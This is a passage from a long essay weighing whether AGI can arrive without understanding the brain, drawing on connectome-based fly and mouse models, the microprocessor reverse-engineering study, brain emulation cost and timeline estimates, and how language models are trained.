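Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, supplied the missing numbers in another way. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The wiring fixed which of the 45,669 model neurons were connected, and the relative strengths of the connections between any two types. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The researchers found these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, much as engineers train an AI system, without using any recordings of neural activity.

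The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types prefer light or dark, and the ten models' typical response was correct for all 32. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the unknown numbers at random instead of by training, the models still predicted light and dark preferences well, but they predicted responses to motion poorly, so training was needed to predict those well.

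The correct wiring and the correct task weren't always enough to determine how a cell would behave. In some of the 50 versions, a particular T4 cell responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. On average, the versions with the wrong direction did less than half a per cent worse at the task. One measurement from a living fly was enough to choose between them, and it also determined how two neighbouring types of cell must behave.

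This approach requires researchers to know what a circuit is for, and they have a good idea for motion detection in a fly but not for most of the human cortex. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Still, the results have encouraged people who think that wiring reveals function. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who helped lead the mapping of the fly's brain, told The Transmitter that such papers were the beginning of "an entirely new field".

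The next step is to give a brain model a body, and this has led to some overstatement. In 2026 The Verge published an article headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer", which *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* cites. A simulated fly that walks convincingly is hard to interpret, because the motor neurons that move a real fly's legs are in the nerve cord, which the map used by Shiu and colleagues doesn't include. If the brain model only sends commands such as "turn left" to a separate program that has learned to walk, the realistic walking is evidence about that program. A better test would be whether the whole simulation predicts what real flies do in situations its builders hadn't used to adjust it.

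### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The most ambitious attempt to combine wiring with activity in a mammal is the MICrONS project, whose main results Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The team showed videos to one mouse and recorded the responses of neurons in about a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. They then cut that tissue into very thin slices and traced its wiring with electron microscopes. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, the recordings cover more than 70,000 excitatory neurons over 14 sessions. The reconstruction includes about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

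Using both kinds of data from the same cells, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* that neurons that respond to similar things are wired together more often than chance would predict. This held within and between layers of the cortex, and between visual areas. What a neuron responded to, such as a certain pattern or movement, helped to predict its connections, but the part of the scene it responded to did not, once they had allowed for how close the cells' branches came to one another. The researchers also trained artificial networks on a simple task and found that similar connections developed.

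This regularity gives some support to Kurzweil's hope that a few principles recur throughout the cortex. But it is a statistical tendency, so it can't be used to work out a particular mouse's wiring. It also doesn't explain how the cortex recognises an object.

The MICrONS researchers also trained an artificial neural network to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to videos. It could predict their responses to kinds of image that were not in its training data, and its description of each neuron's behaviour helped to predict features of that neuron's anatomy. The model is useful because researchers can run experiments on it that would take too long on a mouse. But nobody fully understands such a large network, and it can predict a lot about the neurons' activity without explaining how the neurons produce it.

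### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Researchers who study the brain can't check their methods against a known right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) got around this by testing them on a machine that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and video games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped all of its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it perfectly, record everything and damage any part. They treated the chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviour.

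An engineer would explain the chip as a machine that repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers accordingly. Its adding circuit consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would produce this kind of explanation.

| Method | Result on the chip | Problem |
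|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some | No transistor is specific to one game |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | Some transistors seemed tuned to brightness | They have no direct role in setting it |
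| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
| Using timing to infer which part affects which | Some real links | It missed another real link |
| Reducing all activity to a few patterns | Signals for the clock and for reading or writing memory | Correct, but little help in explaining how the chip computes |

The second row is the most worrying for neuroscience. A researcher might conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong when it is really part of a basic circuit that happens to matter for that game. Neuroscientists draw similar conclusions about the brain when damage to one area takes away one ability.

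Jonas and Kording concluded that more data might not produce understanding if the methods of analysis stayed the same. They acknowledged that a brain isn't a microprocessor and that their choice of games limited the test. If they could have made the chip repeat one calculation, such as addition, removing transistors might have taught them much more.

Other neuroscientists disagreed about how much the failure meant. In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have a lot of redundancy, and their circuits change as they learn. A chip can run different programs on the same hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely agreed with Jonas and Kording that current methods might never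 reveal how the brain computes. Koch, who had calculated that a full analysis of part of the visual cortex was millions of years away, welcomed the "message of humility".

Sejnowski is right that methods suited to a brain could fail on a chip, but the chip should have been easier to analyze in several ways. It has one kind of part and behaves the same way every time, and Jonas and Kording had complete data about it. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) uses artificial networks for the same purpose. They are more like brains than the chip is, because they learn from experience and spread their knowledge over many connections, and researchers can still inspect every part of them.

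In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that Jonas and Kording left out an important method, stimulating small groups of cells to see what happens. An investigator who could set the inputs of one transistor would soon learn how it works. She could then test a few transistors together to discover logic gates, and work up to an adder. Randi and colleagues began doing roughly this in the worm. Benster admits that this approach might stall in a brain, because nobody knows whether a brain has modules that fit together in such a neat hierarchy.

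People also disagree about what would count as understanding a neural circuit. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that a model can reproduce a circuit's inputs and outputs and still miss how the circuit works. It proposes a stricter standard, under which someone who understands a circuit should be able to find the smallest change that would make it behave in some new way. Shiu and colleagues have made a start on meeting that standard for the fly's feeding circuit, since they can often name a single cell that will switch feeding on or off, but nobody can do the equivalent for a human ability such as planning a holiday.

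The microprocessor study doesn't support the conclusion Communications of the ACM drew from it, that "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics". Jonas and Kording's methods failed to explain the chip, but they had an exact working copy of it from the beginning. Others could make that copy because the wiring map was complete and the rule for how a transistor behaves is simple.

### What is unknown about learning and memory

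In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest that neuroscientists may be looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define an artificial network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of connection strengths that nobody can summarise briefly. If brains are similar, as Kurzweil's genome argument suggests, their learning rules may be far simpler than an adult brain. It is therefore especially unfortunate that researchers know so little about those rules.

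The hardest problem is how the brain assigns credit. Suppose a tennis player serves into the net. An enormous number of synapses affected the serve, and the brain somehow has to determine which few to strengthen or weaken before the next one. Neuroscientists know that a synapse often gets stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active at nearly the same time. But that rule depends only on local activity, which doesn't indicate whether the ball went in.

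Dopamine probably helps the brain work out which synapses to change. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than the animal expected, and less when it is worse. But dopamine is released widely, so vast numbers of synapses receive much the same signal. If a million synapses each changed slightly and the next tennis serve went in, the signal wouldn't distinguish the changes that helped from those that did nothing. A learner could find out by trying many variations, but the number of attempts needed would grow with the number of synapses.

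Engineers solve this problem in artificial networks with backpropagation. The computer measures the error in the output and works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed. This calculation reuses the strength of every connection in the reverse direction. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and nobody has found a return path in the brain with matching strengths. In a 2020 review, Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues argued that the many feedback connections in the cortex could carry a rough version of this error information. That is plausible, but no experiment has yet shown that the cortex learns this way.

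How the brain stores memories is also an open question. In 2012 researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT labelled the neurons in a mouse's hippocampus that were active while it learned to fear a particular box. When they later activated those cells with light in a different box, the mouse froze in fear, so the cells were part of the memory or could at least trigger it. In 2015 the same laboratory trained mice and then gave them a drug that prevented the usual strengthening of synapses. The mice no longer froze when they went back to the box, but they still froze when light activated the labelled cells. Some of the memory had survived without the strengthening that most accounts of memory rely on, perhaps in which cells were connected. It is also unclear how a memory can last for decades when a synapse replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks.

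Brains also contain glia, cells that researchers long regarded mainly as support for neurons. The human brain has about as many glia as neurons, and at least some of them take part in computation. When a young zebrafish swims but gets nowhere, glial cells in its brain gradually add up the failed attempts and then make it give up for a while. A map of the fish's neurons alone would miss this step. Nobody knows how common such roles are in mammals.

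Neuromodulators raise a similar difficulty because they can make the same wiring do different things. Randi and colleagues describe them as helping to select connections from a set of possible circuits. A hungry animal and a full one may have nearly identical wiring yet respond to the same food in opposite ways. To predict the response, a researcher needs to know the brain's chemical state as well as its connections.

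### Wiring, activity and computation

These ratings are judgements, and they apply to the level of individual neurons and circuits. Psychologists know a good deal about what human memory and attention can do, but that doesn't explain how neurons do it.

| Animal | Wiring | Activity | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Very good, with maps from several animals | Good, for nearly every neuron in the head | Fair, for some circuits |
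| Fruit fly | Very good, for the whole brain | Fair | Fair, for parts of vision, feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | Poor, with detailed maps of small pieces only | Fair, with thousands of neurons recorded at once | Poor, apart from some early steps in vision |
| Human | Very poor | Poor, since detailed recordings come from a few patients | Very poor |

Knowledge of the brain's wiring has improved most clearly, and further progress depends largely on scaling up existing methods. Knowledge of its activity is patchier because every recording method involves a trade-off. Recording from more neurons usually means recording more slowly, and methods that are safe for healthy people combine the signals of huge numbers of cells.

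The sceptics' third premise is strongest on computation. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that a theory linking the activity of neurons to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive" despite a decade of major advances in recording. He thinks it may even have become more elusive as experimenters moved from tightly controlled tasks to more natural behaviour. Neuroscientists ultimately want to explain natural behaviour, but it uses many abilities at once. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with their three games.

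## How far away is a working computer copy of a human brain?

Copying a brain doesn't require a theory of how it thinks. If whole brain emulation were close, AGI could arrive before anyone understood how the mind works, and the sceptic's second premise would hardly matter.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review progress on five species, from the worm to humans, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They hope to recruit more, which gives them some incentive to make the goal look reachable, but much of what they report is discouraging.

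### From a living brain to a program

To copy the brain of a zebrafish larva, which has about 100,000 neurons, researchers would start while the fish is alive. They would engineer its neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope while the fish reacts to what it sees. They might also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off to see which others respond.

The researchers then kill the fish and use chemicals to fix the brain's structure in place. A machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs every slice. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one to the next. It sometimes splits a neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one, so people check its work, which is called proofreading. Even very rare mistakes cause problems. If the slices are 20 nanometres thick, a nerve fibre one millimetre long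 passes through 50,000 of them. Software that made an average of one mistake per 50,000 slices would trace only 37% of such fibres correctly.

The finished map shows the modellers which neurons connect and through how many synapses. They write an equation for each neuron and adjust the unknown numbers in it until the model's activity matches the films. They then test the model on films they held back, and put it in a simulated body to see whether it swims and turns as the fish did. If it doesn't, they look for what they failed to measure and start again with another fish.

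No team has produced a full emulation of any animal. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have made a good start on the zebrafish. Schons, who led the emulation report, writes in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva and then imaged the same brain. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the researchers expected to finish mapping the brain's wiring in 2026.

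With a human brain, the team would have almost none of the films, because nobody can engineer a living person's neurons to glow, for both ethical and technical reasons. The densest electrodes have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single insertion, for 10 to 20 minutes, in patients who were having brain surgery anyway.

### How much detail is enough?

Zanichelli and colleagues borrow a distinction between simulation and emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of physical detail. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her opinions and style well. If someone asked it about a childhood event she had never written about, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation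 of her brain would retrieve her memory of the event, or report that she didn't have one.

Nobody knows which level of detail to choose. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on several scales, and a model can be detailed on one and crude on another.

| Feature | Little detail | More detail | Most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Invented | Statistical rules based on real tissue | Complete, verified map |
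| Neurons | Simple units with no pulses | Single points that add up inputs and fire | Many compartments, each with its own voltage |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Many, perhaps including cells other than neurons |
| Learning | None | Brief changes in synapses | Synapses strengthen, grow and disappear |
| Neuromodulators | None | One, such as dopamine | Many, which affect one another |
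| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Fine enough for single pulses | Microseconds |

The fly model that Shiu and colleagues built has very simple neurons and no learning, but it was detailed enough to predict which cells make a fly feed. It wouldn't be detailed enough to predict how the fly will behave after learning that a certain smell means danger. The detail a brain copy needs therefore depends on what the copy has to do, and one that counts as AGI has to do nearly everything.

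Researchers could settle the question by building models of one animal at several levels and seeing which behave correctly. They would need good data on all the features in the table, preferably from the same animal, but they don't have it even for the worm.

Recordings alone may not show which model of a brain is right, because different models can fit the same recordings. Suppose neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B, which fire together throughout the recording. A model in which A's synapse has strength 3 and B's has strength 1 predicts C's activity exactly as well as a model with the strengths reversed. Their predictions differ only when A or B fires without the other. A researcher can make that happen in a fish with a pulse of light, but usually can't in a person.

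Learning is probably the hardest feature to copy. Imaging a sliced brain shows the state of every synapse at one moment, but a model also needs the rules by which synapses change over days and weeks. Researchers would have to watch the same synapses repeatedly in a living brain to discover those rules directly, but the methods that show all the synapses work only on dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues think that researchers largely cannot yet track such changes reliably.

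A copy with fixed synapses might talk sensibly for a short while, but it couldn't remember the conversation the next day. Under the psychometric definition of AGI, it would score zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did.

### Large simulations with guessed wiring

Computers have been able to run very large brain models for some time. The Blue Brain Project set out to build detailed models of rat cortex before anyone had large wiring maps of a mammal's brain, so its researchers had to infer the connections. They placed neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of tissue, at densities biologists had measured. The software connected two neurons wherever their branches came close enough, then removed most of these connections until the number of synapses looked realistic.

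A version published in 2024 covers 36 cubic millimetres of cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its spontaneous activity resembled that of living tissue, and the researchers used it to recreate several laboratory experiments. Yves Frégnac, a critic whom Zanichelli and colleagues cite, objected that such a brain has realistic connections only in a statistical sense. His objection has some merit, because a rule that connects neurons based only on closeness misses the extra connections that Ding and colleagues found between neurons with similar responses in mouse cortex.

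The project produced a lot of useful software and careful models of single neurons. But a statistically typical piece of cortex isn't a copy of any rat's cortex, and it contains nothing that a particular rat learned.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China published a much larger simulation, covering all 86 billion neurons in a human brain. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The researchers estimated the wiring from scans of one researcher's brain. In the scan that set the density of neurons, each point covered a cube three millimetres across, which holds nearly two million neurons on average. After tuning, the model's activity correlated fairly well with brain scans (0.75 across the cortex). But many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same average activity in a cube that size, so the correlation is weak evidence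 that the model's arrangement matches the brain's.

The Fudan model shows that a supercomputer can hold a network with as many neurons as a human brain. But its wiring was guessed, and faster processors would have sped up the simulation without making the wiring more accurate. The model therefore illustrates why *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the emulation report, identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

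### Living brains are harder to measure than dead ones

No one has yet recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, researchers have filmed up to a million neurons across the top of the cortex, but only at two images per second, and a neuron can fire many times between images.

Schons calculates that sampling every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse brain and 17.2 trillion for a human brain. The recording of a million mouse neurons produces about 2 million measurements per second, which is 7,000 times too few for a whole mouse brain and 8.6 million times too few for a human brain.

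According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the ability to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a complete recording would be 55 years away for the mouse and about a century away for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues report faster growth since 2008, roughly a hundredfold, which would bring the estimates down to about 33 and 59 years. Physical limits will probably stop the trend before then. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The researchers expect that recording a whole human brain at single-cell resolution will never be possible.

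Mapping the wiring has no comparable limit, because dead tissue stays still and can be divided among as many microscopes as a laboratory can afford. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years. Imaging a human brain in a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes. That would be a huge industrial project, but no known law of physics rules it out.

The plan is therefore to infer what a human neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers would first learn to do this in fish and flies, where they can collect both maps and recordings, and then apply what they learned to a map of a human brain. Electron microscopes show few of the relevant molecules, but a newer method, expansion microscopy, may supply more. It swells the tissue with a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, until synapses are visible under an ordinary light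 microscope and coloured dyes can mark particular proteins.

Emulation at human scale depends on this inference, which Schons himself calls speculative. Lappalainen and colleagues' work on fly vision gives some reason for hope, but they still needed a measurement from a living fly to choose between their models. A human emulation would contain a vast number of similar ambiguities, with very few measurements to resolve them.

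### What a wiring map would cost

The first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish mapping cost about $100 per neuron, so the price has halved roughly every five years. A chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, the price would have to halve every nine months.

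The same chart marks $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as budgets at which a whole map might become affordable. That is about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons and $1.16 for each of a human's 86 billion. These budgets are judgements about what someone might be willing to pay. Schons also considers a human map for $1 billion, which would require a price of about one cent per neuron. All of these budgets cover only the wiring, not the recordings, the modelling or the computers to run an emulation.

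The cost per neuron also depends on the animal. A mouse neuron has longer and more complicated branches than a fly neuron, and Schons puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), a study by the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons quotes the study's cost estimates of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

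Proofreading alone would therefore cost $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. That is well below $1,000, possibly because about three quarters of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small. The cost and labor estimates are consistent, since $7–21 billion divided by 100,000 person-years is $70,000 to $210,000 a year, a believable cost for a trained worker.

Automated proofreading has greatly changed these figures. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tool trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked. It scores each possible join between two fragments by whether the result has the branches and proportions of a real neuron, and it rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

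| Whole mouse map | 2023 estimate | With 80 times less proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $88–263 million |
| Total | $7.2–21.3 billion | $0.3–0.6 billion |

The last column is simple arithmetic and assumes the tool works as well on a whole brain as on smaller samples. Schons gives a similar estimate for a first mouse map, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and thinks recent advances could reduce it to $100 million over about five years. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying a different method. It gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, like a barcode, so that software can recognise the same neuron on both sides of a damaged slice. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

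Once proofreading is this cheap, imaging becomes the main obstacle. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at the 2023 prices, imaging one would cost $480–720 billion, several times the $100 billion threshold even if proofreading were free. Schons multiplies the cost of a cheaper mouse map by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human map, with later ones in the tens of billions because the microscopes would already be paid for. The uncompressed images would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives, though compression could reduce that considerably.

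### Dated estimates

| Source | Made in | Goal | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 2023 | Wiring map of a mouse brain | 2033 to 2038 |
| Schons | 2026 | Accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish | 2029 to 2034 |
| Schons | 2026 | First convincing mouse emulation | 2030s, or ten years later |
| Schons | 2026 | First human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute | 2026 | Human emulation | "Likely a few decades away" |

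The first row is a target for mapping the mouse's brain and doesn't indicate when anyone could run that brain on a computer. The last row comes from an article published in May 2026 by an institute Paul Allen funded, fifteen years after he argued that the Singularity wasn't near. It isn't independent of the other 2026 estimates, because Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote the emulation report. The article cites no survey to support its claim that scientists now think human emulation will eventually happen.

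Schons describes his dates as optimistic, and his date for a human emulation depends on success with a small animal first. With his error bars, the human date ranges from the late 2040s to almost the end of the century. He expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. That is less than his estimate for a first human brain map at current prices, so he must be expecting mapping to get much cheaper.

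He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic model wouldn't strictly be a whole brain emulation, since it wouldn't behave like any particular person. It could still be AGI if it reasoned and learned as people do, so the distinction matters much more to someone hoping to be uploaded than to the argument about the Singularity.

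Slow progress in simulating the worm is the obvious reason to doubt the near-term dates. The worm's map is forty years old, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011, but its virtual worm can do little more than basic crawling. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings almost twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no software can reliably follow. That is a fair point, but other animals are hard to record too. Air-filled tubes run through a fly's brain and scatter light, and a zebrafish larva stays transparent for only a week or two.

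I therefore think 2034 would be early for a convincing copy of a fly or fish brain, and the late 2040s very early for a human one. Even that would be slightly too late for the Singularity Kurzweil predicts in 2045, and far too late to contribute to the human-level AI he predicts by 2029.

### Would advanced AI have to come first?

AI is already essential to mapping, since no one could trace millions of neurons by hand. But PATHFINDER does one narrow job, and a program that predicted a neuron's behaviour from its molecules could be just as specialised. No step in the procedure clearly requires a machine that can do all human cognitive work.

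More capable AI would help with tracing and modelling, and perhaps with designing experiments. Schons doubts that it would speed up the whole process nearly as much, because many of the steps are physical and have to happen in order. Gels take time to swell and microscopes take time to scan, and if the team discovered that it had missed an important molecule, it might have to prepare and scan another brain. Testing would also be slow. At the Fudan simulation's best speed, one day of an emulated person's life would take 65 days to run, so checking whether she still remembered a conversation a year later would take 65 years. Faster hardware could fix this, but it wouldn't speed up the chemistry.

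So AGI doesn't have to come before emulation, but it probably will if engineers can build it from scratch within the next twenty years. If they can't, emulation might come first, but researchers would have to develop it without AGI's help, which makes the later part of Schons's range more likely.

A project to copy the brain could also affect AGI long before it was finished. To predict how a fish's synapses change, researchers would have to discover a rule for how brains learn, and an engineer could try it in an artificial network the same week.

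## Can AGI be built without understanding the brain?

An accurate copy of a human brain is probably decades away. Building a mind from scratch, the last route on AI Impacts' list, might be faster. People who think this can succeed usually cite evolution, aircraft, or the history of AI.

### Evolution and aircraft

Intelligence doesn't have to come from a designer who understands it. Over more than half a billion years, natural selection produced human minds capable of algebra by preserving variations that helped animals survive and reproduce.

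That leaves open how long a blind search would take. Evolution tested its designs on countless animals, each living in a real environment, and no laboratory has the resources to repeat that. Engineers can plan ahead and don't have to raise an animal to test each design, but nobody knows whether these advantages would save enough time.

*How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, argues that our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if evolution produced intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it was would live on one of those planets. Octopuses are better evidence, because they evolved large brains separately from humans, and our last common ancestor was probably a small worm-like animal. But octopuses did not reach human-level intelligence, so the final steps to it may still have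 taken unusual luck.

The aeroplane is the usual example of engineers matching nature without copying it. The Wright brothers used fixed wings and propellers, and they didn't need to know how a feather grows. Overcoming Bias' *Allen & Greaves On Ems* quotes Allen and Greaves on simulating a bird's flight, but the Wrights didn't need such a simulation.

The Wrights did take one important idea from birds. Wilbur noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built an aircraft with wings that twisted too. They also knew exactly what they wanted from a wing. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of up to 200 small wing shapes. Nobody has an equally direct way to measure how close a design is to general intelligence.

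An aeroplane does far less than a bird. It can't land on a twig, feed itself or raise young, and it doesn't need to, because people only wanted to travel by air. AGI can't be that narrow, so comparing it to an aeroplane better supports the claim that engineers can match some human abilities without copying the brain than the claim that they can build AGI that way.

### The Bitter Lesson

The history of AI offers a more direct argument. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods using ever cheaper computing beat methods with built-in human knowledge. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In his account, researchers write what they know about a problem into a program, and the program improves for a while and then stops. Meanwhile, computers get much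 faster, and someone overtakes the program with a simpler method that can use the extra speed.

Chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mostly on searching huge numbers of positions. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, features learned by neural networks replaced features designed by hand.

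Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down. He would give a machine only the methods it needs to discover that complexity for itself. If he is right, a programmer doesn't need a theory of how people recognise a face or understand a joke.

But all these examples have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), who reposted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing plus general methods keeps winning, but asks for what range of problems. People also had to invent the general methods, and they may have to invent another before machines can do everything.

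Sutton himself doesn't regard language models as a good example of his lesson. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they learn from what people have written, not from their own experience. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

### How engineers train a language model

Building a language model involves roughly these steps:

1. Engineers collect trillions of words of text and filter out the worst of it. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
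2. They choose the layout of an artificial neural network, including how many layers it has and how information passes between them. They set the strengths of its connections, called weights, to random numbers, so at this stage it can do nothing useful.
3. The network receives a passage such as "She put the kettle on to make some" and gives every possible next token a probability.
4. The computer compares this with the token that really came next and calculates the error, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. If it gave "tea" a probability of 0.01, the error is 4.6. If it gave 0.9, the error is 0.1.
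5. Backpropagation then calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the computer adjusts every weight by the rule *new weight = old weight − η × slope*. The slope is the change in error per unit change in that weight, and η is a small number that keeps the adjustments gentle. The computer repeats this over the whole collection of text.
6. Engineers then train the model on examples of good answers, and on problems a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

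People design the network's layout, error measure and learning rule, and choose the training text and problems, but training finds the weights. No engineer wrote a rule that kettles boil water or, to use Allen and Greaves's example, that tightrope walkers have excellent balance. Engineers also can't explain the finished weights in detail, so they have built machines with some human abilities without understanding those abilities in either the brain or the machine.

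However, human brains produced nearly all the text that language models are trained on, so the models learn from the products of working minds even though their designers know little about how those minds work. Imitating what people have already written may be much easier for a model than discovering something new.

### What AI took from neuroscience

Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that brain research had helped AI more than many engineers realised. Their history starts with the artificial neuron, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the sum reaches a threshold.

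Vision is the clearest case of AI borrowing directly from the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one particular place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on the two kinds of cell, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. These convolutional networks use the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of it.

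Reinforcement learning began partly with psychologists, who found that animals learn most when an outcome surprises them. Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this into an algorithm based on the prediction error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate for the situation it was in. The algorithm already existed in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used it to help explain the brain by showing that dopamine neurons behave much as if they signalled δ.

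Other parts of modern AI owe much less to neuroscience.

| Part of a language model | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Units that add up weighted inputs | Neuroscience (1943) |
| Learning from rewards | Psychology and control theory |
| Backpropagation | Calculus |
| The transformer, the usual network layout | Research on machine translation (2017) |
| Fast parallel chips | Video games |

The transformer uses attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw on the most relevant earlier words. The name comes from psychology, but the mechanism's inventors were trying to improve machine translation.

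AI researchers have borrowed ideas from brain research, but they had most of those ideas by the 1990s, when scientists were still very far from understanding the brain. AGI may require some knowledge of the brain, but engineers may already have enough of it.

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and many colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that engineers need more from neuroscience. They think AI still lacks the movement and sensing skills that animals evolved long before humans began to talk. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the behaviour of a real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam.

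### What machines could do by late 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests how well a machine copes with something unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models could often identify what a single move did but inferred incorrectly how the game worked.

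According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% by September, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

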